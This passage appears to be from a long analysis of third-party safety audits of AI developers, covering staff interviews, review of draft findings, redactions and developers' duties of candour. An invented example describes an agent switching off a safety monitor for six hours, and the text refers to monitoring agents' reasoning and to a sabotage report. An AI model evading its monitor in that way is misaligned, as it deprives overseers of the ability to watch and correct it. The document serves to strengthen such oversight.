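This example uses invented numbers to show how much difference a manager's presence could make. Suppose an auditor is 80% confident, before any interviews, that a developer has no serious safety problem. If there is no problem, an employee reports no concerns 98% of the time and raises a false alarm the other 2%. If there is a problem, the employee reports no concerns 90% of the time in front of a manager and 50% of the time in private.

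Imagine 1,000 such developers, of which 800 have no problem and 200 have one. The auditor interviews one employee at each.

| | Before a manager | In private |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurances from the 800 developers without a problem | 784 | 784 |
| Reassurances from the 200 developers with a problem | 180 | 100 |
| Chance that all is well after a reassurance | 81% | 89% |
| Concerns from the 800 developers without a problem | 16 | 16 |
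| Concerns from the 200 developers with a problem | 20 | 100 |
| Chance of a problem after a concern | 56% | 86% |

A reassurance given in front of a manager raises the auditor's confidence from 80% to only 784/964, or about 81%, so the interview adds almost nothing. A reassurance given in private raises it to 784/884, or about 89%. That still leaves a chance of more than one in ten that something is wrong, because half of the employees who could have reported a problem stayed silent even in private.

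In the table, a damaging admission is weaker evidence when a manager is present, even though the employee took a risk to make it, because the table assumes that false alarms are equally common in both settings. In practice they may be rarer when a manager is present. An employee with a grudge or a half-remembered rumour might make a false claim in private but hesitate in front of a manager who could contradict it on the spot. The manager's presence reduces true admissions to a fifth, from 100 to 20, so an admission made in front of a manager is stronger evidence only if false alarms fall to less than a fifth, from 16 to 3 or fewer. If they fell to 2, the chance of a problem after such an admission would be 20/22, or about 91%. A manager who knows the facts and doesn't dispute the admission adds further support.

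It is hard to know whether false alarms fall that far, and the auditor should investigate a serious admission whether or not managers are present. Their presence matters most when staff give reassurances, because an auditor who hears one is tempted to stop investigating.

Interviewing more employees helps less when their answers depend on one another. If ten employees each gave an independent reassurance in front of a manager, the auditor's confidence would rise to about 90%. If all ten had attended the same briefing and would give the same answer whatever the truth, the last nine interviews would add nothing, and confidence should stay at about 81%. Even without coaching, a whole team may sincerely believe that a monitor was running because the same engineer told all of them so. The auditor can reduce this problem by asking each person how they know, and by choosing people from different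 teams, including some who have left the company.

### Evidence from factory audits

Nobody has measured how a manager's presence affects staff interviews at an AI developer. The closest evidence comes from clothing and toy factories, whose customers have paid for audits of working conditions since the 1990s. Auditors there usually interview workers, and campaigners have long complained that managers tell the workers what to say. No experiment appears to have randomized whether a manager attended the interviews, but two studies are relevant.

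Niklas Egels-Zandén (2007) studied nine Chinese factories that supplied Swedish toy retailers. Researchers interviewed workers without giving the factories notice and compared their answers with the retailers' codes of conduct. All nine factories broke the codes, and more than two-thirds failed to meet most of the standards studied. The retailers' monitors had missed much of this because the factories kept up an official version of their operations for inspections. The study can't separate the effect of privacy from that of surprise or falsified records, and its sample is small. But it shows that formal audits can miss serious problems that workers are able and willing to describe to someone else.

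In a later experiment that better isolated the effect of fear, Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh about harassment by their supervisors. They told some workers that the survey would automatically record a random share of "no" answers as "yes", so a supervisor who somehow saw a "yes" could not be sure the worker had said it. With this deniability, reports of physical and sexual harassment, adjusted for the false entries, rose to nearly four times the level in the ordinary survey. No supervisor was listening in either case, so privacy alone had left most of the harassment hidden.

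Unlike Bangladeshi garment workers, AI researchers can usually find another well-paid job, though they may have more money at stake and have signed strict confidentiality agreements. The effect probably runs in the same direction for both groups, but its size among garment workers isn't a reliable guide to its size among researchers.

### What is known about interviews at AI developers

METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them "forthcoming and collaborative". Its description of these conversations doesn't mention whether a manager or lawyer attended any of them, so readers can't tell how freely the researchers could speak. This omission matters less because the report's main findings are based on transcripts and messages.

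A manager's presence would matter much more in an investigation that depended on testimony. In March 2024, OpenAI returned Sam Altman to its board after an investigation found that his conduct had not required his removal the previous November. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to share what they knew with the investigators. The investigation's conclusion may have been correct, but employees' silence would be poor evidence for it if they had no confidential way to speak.

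According to NDTV, METR proposed on 14 October 2026 that developers allow private interviews with their staff. METR also asked for timely publication and openness about limits on access. Private interviews would keep managers out of the room, but a developer could still choose whom the auditor met.

Under the agreement that Anthropic announced the next day, METR's evaluators work in the company's offices, where they can have unscheduled conversations with staff. These may be worth more than a formal right to an interview. The terms described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* encourage employees to treat the evaluators as colleagues, but include no promise to protect an employee who says something damaging.

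Developers and evaluators had discussed placing company observers with embedded teams, but Reuters did not say whether the observers would also attend interviews. Even if they did not, an observer who sat with the evaluators all day would see which employees came to talk to them.

OpenAI's arrangements from November are more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors really seemed to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI's descriptions of the assessments, quoted by thezvi, are consistent with this. They list researchers "who can provide context" as a resource for Apollo and Transluce, but only model checkpoints, records of training and testing, and monitoring data for METR's first assessment. METR may get some interviews too, because ITPro reports that OpenAI has said more generally that assessors' access can include discussions with the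 responsible researchers and engineers.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo needs either independent proof or OpenAI's attestation before it can publish what an employee said, so interviews serve largely as leads. A financial auditor would approve of looking for independent proof, but the attestation is more troubling because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard to ask for one. If only a few employees knew the fact, OpenAI may be able to work out who revealed it. An employee who understood this might say nothing, even in a private interview.

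### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on making its models safe. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigators.

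Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. By his account, the company gave this reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

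Balesni said that in his exit call, OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He called the reasons given for the dismissals a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid.

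OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter had discussed. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it forgave mistakes made in good faith. They did not say what information was involved or who had received it, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

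Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI retaliated, since the company and the former employees each have an obvious interest in their own account. OpenAI may also have found something about a named person that it cannot fairly publish, and the employees may not know everything the investigation found.

The value of later interviews depends less on why Korbak was dismissed than on what the remaining staff believe about it. If he did break a rule, his colleagues know that a person whose job was to talk to an auditor could be dismissed over how he did it, with no public explanation of what was allowed. If he didn't, they have even more reason to be careful. The claim that staff are afraid comes mainly from the people OpenAI dismissed, and nobody has published a measurement of that fear. But an auditor who interviewed OpenAI's staff that November would have been unwise to treat a lack of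 complaints as reassuring.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, was meant to help staff speak up, and describes them feeling safe and supported when they do. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy among frontier AI companies. AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies and had given OpenAI detailed advice on the previous version, so it was partly judging the results of its own work. The policy also, sensibly, lists breaking security rules as an example of misconduct. But for an employee about to answer an auditor's question, the instruction to speak up may conflict with the instruction to follow security rules.

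### Who may attend interviews in other fields

British and American workplace safety inspectors can question workers in private. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector can require anyone who may have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. The witness may choose one person to attend, and the inspector decides whether to admit anyone else. Trying to prevent a witness from answering is a crime. Prosecutors cannot use compelled answers as evidence against the person who gave them, so witnesses have one less reason to stay silent.

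In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives inspectors the right to question employers and employees privately. An ordinary worker can decline a voluntary interview, but the inspectors' agency can then issue a subpoena. When an inspector questions a manager, the company's lawyer normally attends, because a manager's statements may count as the company's own. The Act also forbids employers to punish workers for taking part, but a worker who is punished has only 30 days to complain to the agency.

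The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture has stronger rights, because prisoners are in much greater danger than most employees. Under the treaty that created it, its members choose whom to interview and speak to them without witnesses, apart from a translator if they need one. Governments may not punish anyone for giving the subcommittee information, "whether true or false". Without the last phrase, an official could punish a prisoner simply by declaring the statement false. An AI developer could likewise promise not to discipline employees for anything they tell an auditor within the agreed scope. This would protect an employee who revealed trade secrets to the auditor, but the auditor is already bound to keep them confidential, and the promise would not cover disclosures to anybody else.

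A right to private interviews does little good if witnesses are too frightened to use it. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi officials and scientists privately, inside or outside the country. By late January 2003 the inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and all had insisted on having an Iraqi official present. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, suggested that they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. By early March, 10 of the 38 people asked had accepted the inspectors' terms. Blix still doubted that anyone could ensure that an interview inside Iraq was free of undue influence.

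After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so the scientists who had denied that Iraq had them were mostly telling the truth. Their denials had carried little weight because a frightened scientist would have said the same thing if the weapons had existed. Scientists in a dictatorship also had cause to refuse private interviews whether or not the weapons existed, so the refusals were weak evidence too, though supporters of the war had treated them as a sign of concealment.

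American air-accident investigators are more willing to admit observers with a stake in the outcome. The NTSB invites companies and other organisations that can supply technical experts to join an investigation as "parties". The airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union often take part, and their experts may sit in on interviews and ask questions, so a pilot may describe an accident in front of someone from the airline. The NTSB gets people who know how the aircraft works, and the companies can fix a dangerous fault before the final report.

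Several rules limit the parties' influence. The NTSB chooses the parties, leads the interviews and writes its analysis without the parties. No party may send a lawyer or an insurer to represent it, and a witness can bring a representative. The parties also have conflicting interests, so the union's expert has a reason to object if the airline's expert asks a witness leading questions. Flight recorders provide evidence that doesn't depend on testimony. Even so, RAND warned in a 2000 study that the parties have a conflict of interest, because they are often defendants in lawsuits over the same accident.

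After the Boeing panel blew out, Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, worried that attention to factory workers' names would discourage them from talking. She told senators that the agency would use its authority to protect their identities. An AI developer that cited air-accident investigations to justify a manager's presence in interviews would have to copy these protections too. When only an employee, a manager and an auditor are in the room, there is no opposing party, and the auditor often has nothing like a flight recorder to check the answers against.

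### A rule for grading testimony

An auditor can grade a statement by whether it is corroborated, whether the interview was private, and whether the witness was protected. Corroboration must come from a source independent of the witness, such as a log that existed before the audit. An interview is private if nobody chosen by the developer attended and the developer does not receive a record of who said what. A witness is protected if the developer has promised in writing not to punish honest answers and someone outside the witness's chain of command can enforce that promise.

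| Conditions | What a reassurance supports | What a damaging statement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | A finding, as strong as the corroborating evidence | A finding, as strong as the corroborating evidence |
| Private and protected, but uncorroborated | A qualified conclusion, labelled as testimony | Further investigation, and publication as testimony if the auditor cannot settle it |
| Private or protected, but not both | Very little without other evidence | Further investigation |
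| Neither private nor protected | No more than the developer's own claim | Further investigation, with a note of whether the manager disputed it |

Corroboration comes first because good evidence can make up for even a badly run interview. In the worked example, suppose the auditor also checked a log that would look clean at 98% of developers without a problem and 5% of those with one. A clean log would raise the auditor's confidence from 80% to almost 99% without any interview. Protection is worth having when no such log exists. If a reassurance reduced the share of employees who stayed silent in private from 50% to 30%, it would raise confidence to about 93%, compared with 89% without it.

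If an audit report does not make clear who attended an interview, readers should assume it was not private. Auditors can avoid this by publishing how many interviews they held, how many had someone from the developer in the room, and who chose the witnesses. On the public evidence, this rule would give the least weight to an uncorroborated reassurance from one of the nine OpenAI researchers. Their remark about message boards in May deserves more weight, since it reflected badly on their employer and OpenAI's technical report later described the same behaviour.

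## What do the two sides owe each other over draft findings?

The developer usually sees an auditor's draft findings before the public does. It can then point out factual errors, such as a wrong date, or details that would be dangerous to publish. It can also ask for a milder verdict, and an auditor who hopes to be invited back has some reason to agree.

### Why the developer should see a draft

The developer knows its own systems better than the auditor does, so it can catch mistakes that nobody else would notice. The auditor may have confused two models with similar names, or counted a test server as part of the public service. If the report is published with such a mistake, readers may doubt the parts that are right.

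Sharing a draft can also lead to better evidence. OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice after METR's drafts described gaps in the data. If METR had published its first draft immediately, the public would have had a much poorer report.

Some drafts describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and an auditor can similarly publish the finding but hold back the technical part. In fairness, the people a report criticises should also have a chance to answer before their colleagues and future employers read it, since "the team responsible for monitoring" may be only four people.

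The developer can do all this without any power to approve the report. But review can turn into editorial control even if the contract contains no veto. A developer might send 200 comments two days before publication, or object to every new version of a paragraph until the auditor gives up. The auditor may also soften a sentence before the developer has commented on it, to avoid an argument.

Seeing the findings early also lets the developer prepare its own account. For example, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident drew on METR's investigation.

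### Four kinds of comment

Developers' comments on a draft mostly fall into four kinds, and a different party should have the last word on each.

| Comment | Example | Who decides | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | "The test ran on 4 May, not 14 May." | The auditor, after checking the evidence | Any correction that changes a finding |
| Redaction | "Remove the number of chips we used." | The developer, within categories agreed in advance | A mark in the text, the reason, and whether a conclusion depends on the missing words |
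| Disagreement with a judgement | "We don't consider this gap serious." | The auditor | The developer's reply, published with the report |
| Tone or emphasis | "Please move this out of the summary." | The auditor | The request and the auditor's response |

A developer may present a disagreement as a factual correction. "It is factually incorrect that our monitoring was inadequate" sounds like a correction, but nobody could determine from a log what counts as adequate. The auditor can ask what evidence would prove the comment right. If a document would, the developer should supply it. A comment that no evidence could prove is probably a disagreement and belongs in the developer's reply.

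The auditor can't simply overrule the developer on a redaction, because the secret belongs to the developer. But it can ask the developer to remove as few words as possible and to accept a general description in their place. Readers learn far more from "The developer used [number removed] chips" than from a missing paragraph.

The comments most useful to readers are often disagreements about judgements. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both views are public, so readers can compare the arguments. They would have learned less from a negotiated sentence that neither side objected to.

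Requests about tone are the hardest to handle. Some are justified. If a monitor missed two alerts out of fifty, saying it "failed" may mislead readers, and "missed two of fifty alerts" is both milder and more accurate. But most people read only the summary, so an auditor who moves a finding from the first page to an appendix hides it from most readers without changing any facts. The auditor should change a finding's wording or placement only if doing so would give readers a more accurate idea of what happened.

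The auditor could publish the developer's requests that affected a finding or its prominence, and leave out minor edits that readers don't need to see. It could keep the full marked-up draft and give a copy to the developer's board or a regulator. OpenAI kept a similar list when outside assessors reviewed its tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

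### OpenAI's terms for external testers

In November 2025, OpenAI published the terms it offers outside testers, with excerpts from its contracts. OpenAI reviews and approves the testers' publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy". Confidentiality is a reasonable ground for review, but approval for accuracy lets the developer decide what counts as accurate in a report about itself.

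The contracts give OpenAI more power than this explanation suggests. One excerpt requires testers to get written approval before publishing anything and does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. It also treats anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. A tester who found a serious danger a week before a launch could not warn the public without the company's permission. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so the tester might also need permission to disclose the approval requirement.

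A third excerpt is milder because it exempts results that researchers obtain from a publicly available version of the technology, and most of its confidentiality duties lapse after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it tries to enable publication and never makes payment depend on the results. METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have all published reports after this kind of review. According to Sato, the redactions to METR's report on GPT-5 included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. So OpenAI may have used its power sparingly, but outsiders would not necessarily know if it had refused to approve a report.

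### METR's two reports of 2026

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. After the four companies approved what it could disclose, METR wrote the public report and sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date. METR says it sent the draft as a courtesy, "explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval". It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to the companies' comments.

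A week gives a developer time to check facts without giving it enough time to wear an auditor down. But the companies had already used their main power over the text when they decided what METR could disclose. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It had to leave out some interesting details that supported its main claims, and the report does not mark where they were. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This may have made cooperation easier, but a reader might reasonably want to know which company had the weakest monitoring.

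OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the Hugging Face report, except a general description of the scope and terms. This right was very broad because nearly everything the investigators learned at OpenAI was confidential. METR tried to agree with OpenAI on a description of each redaction. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

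METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the other passages and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Where METR wasn't sure what part of a passage meant, it also used angle brackets. Readers can therefore see where METR's interpretation has replaced an agent's words, which is probably the best way to handle this kind of redaction.

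The effects of OpenAI's other comments are much harder to trace. METR discloses that it made corrections and edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to feedback from OpenAI. It doesn't list these edits, so readers can't tell whether METR corrected a date or softened a criticism. METR deserves credit for mentioning the edits at all, but publishing the few most important ones would have let readers judge how much they mattered.

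### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters anonymously that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters had also seen a contract under which developers can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent.

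Anthropic replied that the description did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked and built a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

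Both replies are consistent with the Reuters report. Anthropic denied only that the description applied to all of its discussions. OpenAI could give up the right to approve a whole report and still control much of its content if OpenAI alone decided what was confidential. But companies often open a negotiation by asking for more than they expect to get, and Anthropic's agreement with METR a week later did not give Anthropic a veto.

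Anthropic's reason for approving new evaluators' reports is weak. Factual review and redaction deal with the greater risk that a newcomer will make mistakes or reveal a secret by accident. The power to block a report is more dangerous when the evaluator is new. METR could complain publicly and be heard, whereas a small firm on its first contract might have no other work to show.

OpenAI's agreements in November were better than the terms it published a year earlier. Transluce has editorial control over its report, although OpenAI will see it first and can request redactions. Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with those of other assessments.

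### When redaction leaves only the conclusion

Even without a veto, a developer can remove most of what a reader would need to check the auditor's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions.

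METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

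Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information. It would also help other companies go faster, he argued, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He said Anthropic was still weighing the decision and would publish its own analysis.

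His argument is plausible, since explaining why research became faster also tells others how to speed it up. It was also convenient for a company that planned to sell shares to the public that month. Before the next assessment, the two sides could arrange for an independent expert to check METR's interpretation against the redacted evidence without revealing anything to competitors.

### A true correction and a misleading silence

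A developer can also mislead readers by what it leaves out of its comments. Suppose an auditor sends a developer this invented sentence:

> In May, the monitor scanned 92% of the agents' actions, and the developer knows of no agent that evaded it.

The developer replies, "The correct figure is 97%," which is true because the auditor had overlooked one of the data centres. But after the auditor wrote the draft, an engineer discovered that an agent had switched off the monitor for six hours in May, and the developer doesn't mention it. The auditor corrects the figure and publishes the sentence, although its second half is now false.

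An honest comment would have been: "The correct figure is 97%. We have also found that an agent switched off the monitor for six hours in May, and we attach the log." The auditor would still have corrected the figure in the developer's favor, but would also have rewritten the rest.

Suppose instead that the developer had sent no comments. Its silence could still mislead the auditor, who sent the draft to find out what was wrong with it and would naturally take no reply as confirmation. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that one of the main securities rules against misleading investors covers half-truths but not pure silence. The Court compared this to the difference between a child who says he had dessert, when he ate a whole cake, and a child who says nothing. An audit agreement can cover silence too by requiring the developer to confirm that it knows of nothing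 that would make the draft materially misleading.

Accurate corrections can also mislead if the developer makes them selectively. Suppose 20 teams each handle 80% of their alerts on time, but the auditor's draft gives 90% for ten of them and 70% for the other ten. The errors cancel out, so the draft's overall average of 80% is right. If the developer corrects only the ten figures that are too low, the report has half as many errors, but its main finding, the overall average, rises to an incorrect 85%.

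### Candour on both sides

The developer should correct errors in its favour as readily as errors against it. It should also volunteer evidence against a favourable finding, even if the auditor didn't ask for it. OpenAI did something like this when it told METR how little of the Hugging Face attack the first set of transcripts covered.

This duty should cover only information that could materially change a conclusion, because volunteering every document with some bearing on a finding would overwhelm the auditor. But it has to cover more than what one manager knows. In the example, the person who corrected the figure might never have heard about the engineer's discovery. The developer should ask the relevant teams before it replies, and name someone responsible for doing so.

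The duty should continue after publication. If the engineer had discovered the evasion a month later, the developer should still have told the auditor, who could then have issued a correction. A developer that reports bad news late in an audit should not look worse than one that conceals it, so the auditor should tell readers when the developer volunteered a finding.

Candour towards an auditor can also help the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates" how much its development was accelerating. METR could say so partly because Anthropic had given it the private version. Anthropic was evidently more candid with METR than with the public, but it let METR point out the difference, though the public did not hear about it until November.

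The auditor's first duty is to give the developer a fair chance to reply, which means sharing the evidence behind a criticism and allowing enough time to check it. If the auditor adds a serious new criticism after the developer has seen the draft, it should send that part again. It should also include evidence in the developer's favour and set a deadline after which it will publish even without a reply.

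The auditor's other main duty is to disclose material changes to its draft. METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of which covers the 11 February version of the report, and each includes an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. An auditor could do the same for a private draft without publishing it. For example, it could write, "We originally rated this problem as serious. The developer then gave us logs showing that it lasted for one day, and we now rate it as minor." Readers would then know that the developer influenced the rating and had a good reason to do so.

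### Published replies and private warnings

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has long dealt with this problem. It normally sends an agency the draft, prints the agency's reply in the final report and responds to the main objections. An agency that thinks a finding is unfair therefore has to object in a letter that Congress and journalists can read.

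Under federal law, the GAO can give an agency more than 30 days to comment on a draft report only if the agency shows that a longer period is necessary and likely to produce a more accurate report. It cannot delay a report because the agency missed the deadline. The final report must also disclose any significant change that the agency's comments led to in a finding, conclusion or recommendation, and explain the reasons for it. Under the same rule, METR would have had to say whether comments on its draft had significantly changed any of its conclusions about the Hugging Face incident, though it would not have had to disclose changes of tone.

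AI auditors could copy most of this, though 30 days would be a long time after a six-week pilot. The GAO's independence would be harder to copy, because its authority and budget come from Congress and an agency annoyed by one audit cannot refuse the next.

British public inquiries handle criticism more privately. Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, the chair of a statutory inquiry may not include significant criticism of anyone in the report without first sending that person a warning letter and giving them a reasonable opportunity to respond. The letter sets out the proposed criticism and the facts and evidence behind it, and both sides must keep it confidential.

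The practice is often called "Maxwellisation", after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the 1970s after government inspectors reported that he was unfit to run a public company. The Court of Appeal ruled against him, finding that the inspectors had not needed to show him their tentative conclusions. Inquiries nevertheless became more careful about warning people of criticism, and the process can be slow. Critics blamed it for some of the delay to the Iraq war inquiry, which began in 2009 and reported in 2016.

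A large developer has lawyers and a press office, so it can defend itself in a published reply. An engineer whom readers might identify has neither, and publishing a draft accusation could harm them even if they later prove it wrong. An AI auditor could therefore publish the company's reply but warn individuals privately.

### Written representations and the ban on misleading auditors

Near the end of an audit, financial auditors ask managers for a signed letter of "written representations", rather than relying on them to volunteer problems while commenting on a draft. Under the international standard, managers must confirm that they have given the auditor all the relevant information and access, and that the accounts reflect every transaction. The letter must be dated close to the auditor's report, so managers cannot rely on a confirmation they gave before a late discovery.

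Auditors know that managers can sign a false letter, and the standard says that representations are not sufficient evidence on their own. But if managers will not confirm that they have provided the information, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

OpenAI's attestations to its assessors cover particular facts, such as whether transcripts were unredacted, whereas a representation letter for an AI audit would cover the whole engagement. In it, a senior manager could confirm that the developer had disclosed every known incident within the scope, had searched for evidence against the draft's conclusions, and would report anything it found later. The letter would make somebody responsible for asking whether the evidence was complete, though it would not prove that it was. A manager who knew about the engineer's discovery would have to disclose it or sign a false statement.

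British company law already requires something similar for company accounts. If the accounts are audited, the directors' report must normally state that no director knows of relevant information that the auditor lacks. Each director must also have taken the steps they ought to have taken to find out. A director who knowingly or recklessly allows a false statement in the report can go to prison for up to two years.

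After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act and the rules made under it forbid directors and officers of publicly traded companies to coerce, manipulate or mislead the accountant who audits the company's financial statements, or to leave out a material fact if the omission makes their other statements misleading. The ban on omissions would cover the developer's reply about the 97% if the reply were about the company's accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rules, has said that threatening to cancel an auditor's contract because of a disagreement over the accounts might break them.

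If Anthropic sells shares to the public, its directors and officers will have to follow these rules when they deal with its accountants. The rules would not protect METR, because it does not audit Anthropic's financial statements.

### Which duties bind a private developer?

Britain has considered a more general duty of candour for the public sector in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which the government introduced in September 2025. The bill is widely known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster that led to the deaths of 97 football fans, whom the police falsely blamed. It would require public authorities and officials to volunteer relevant information to inquiries, inquests and certain other investigations, and would make it a crime to withhold such information intentionally or recklessly. The bill had not become law by January 2026, when the government postponed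 its next debate in the House of Commons after bereaved families and members of Parliament objected to the government's plans for the intelligence services.

As introduced, the bill would apply to private companies only in limited circumstances, such as when they provide a service for a public authority. An AI developer that ran part of a public service might have to be candid with an inquiry into that service's failure, but the bill would give it no duties to an auditor it had hired itself.

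| Duty | Does it bind a private AI developer? |
|---|---|
| GAO rules on agency comments | No. They govern the GAO's reports on public bodies |
| British inquiry warnings | No. They bind the inquiry's chair, though they would protect a developer facing criticism |
| Written representations | In practice yes, but only in the audit of its accounts |
| US ban on misleading auditors | Only if its shares trade publicly, and only for its financial statements |
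| British candour bill | Not in general, even if it becomes law |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Yes, when it answers the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Yes. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| The audit contract | Yes, as far as its terms go |

The Californian law might conceivably apply to a developer's comments on an auditor's draft, because its wording is not limited to public statements. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it creates no general duty to volunteer information to an auditor. So in most voluntary safety audits, the developer owes the auditor candour only if the contract requires it.

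Legislators could change this, because they have already imposed a duty of candour on private companies in health and social care. Since 2015, private hospitals and care homes in England have had to tell patients when something goes wrong with their care and causes significant harm. They must apologise and explain what they know, even if the patient hasn't asked.

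## What can be concluded from an audit run on the developer's terms?

An auditor whose contract requires little of the developer can still write an honest report if the auditor draws only the conclusions its access supports. Reports on AI developers usually describe the audit's limits in a separate section, which a reader interested only in the conclusion may skip. Financial auditors must state a serious limit on their work in the conclusion itself.

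### Clean opinions, qualified opinions and refusals

Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, a financial auditor who could not get some of the evidence must judge whether the gap is material and whether it is pervasive. A gap is material if it could hide an error big enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. It is pervasive if such errors could be spread through the accounts, or could affect a part so large or basic that the rest means little without it.

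| What the auditor found | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| Evidence is missing | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The auditor can still give a clean opinion if the missing evidence could not have revealed a material error. In a qualified opinion, the auditor endorses the accounts "except for" the possible effects of a gap in the evidence, which the auditor describes. In a disclaimer, the auditor refuses to give an opinion. For example, an auditor might qualify the opinion after missing the annual stock count at one warehouse, but would probably have to disclaim if a fire had destroyed most of the sales records.

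The rules are stricter when managers cause the gap in evidence. The auditor must ask them to lift the restriction, tell the board if they refuse, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If these steps fail and the gap is pervasive, the auditor should resign where the law and the circumstances allow. Under a related standard, auditors must not accept a job if managers have already imposed a limit that would lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires the audit.

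A developer can avoid all this by writing the limit into the scope. If the contract covers seven questions, evidence about an eighth doesn't count as missing, because nobody agreed to look for it. Financial auditors offer a separate service, called "agreed-upon procedures", for clients who want only particular checks. In these engagements, they report what they found and state that they are giving no opinion. The Hugging Face investigation was partly like this, since OpenAI had agreed to the questions in advance, but METR and Redwood Research chose many of their own methods and drew conclusions. A reader of such a report has to ask whether the auditors answered the agreed questions and what those questions left out.

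METR's Hugging Face report opens with a statement about what OpenAI removed, which is already a kind of opinion on the redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR calls such a statement "qualified" if something important is missing. The statement covers only what METR saw but could not publish. A second line could cover evidence that METR asked for but never received, which is the more serious problem.

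### A narrow claim and a broad claim

An audit can test a developer's claim only if the claim is clear enough for evidence to count against it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI now defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and wants each claim to include its conditions, assumptions and limits.

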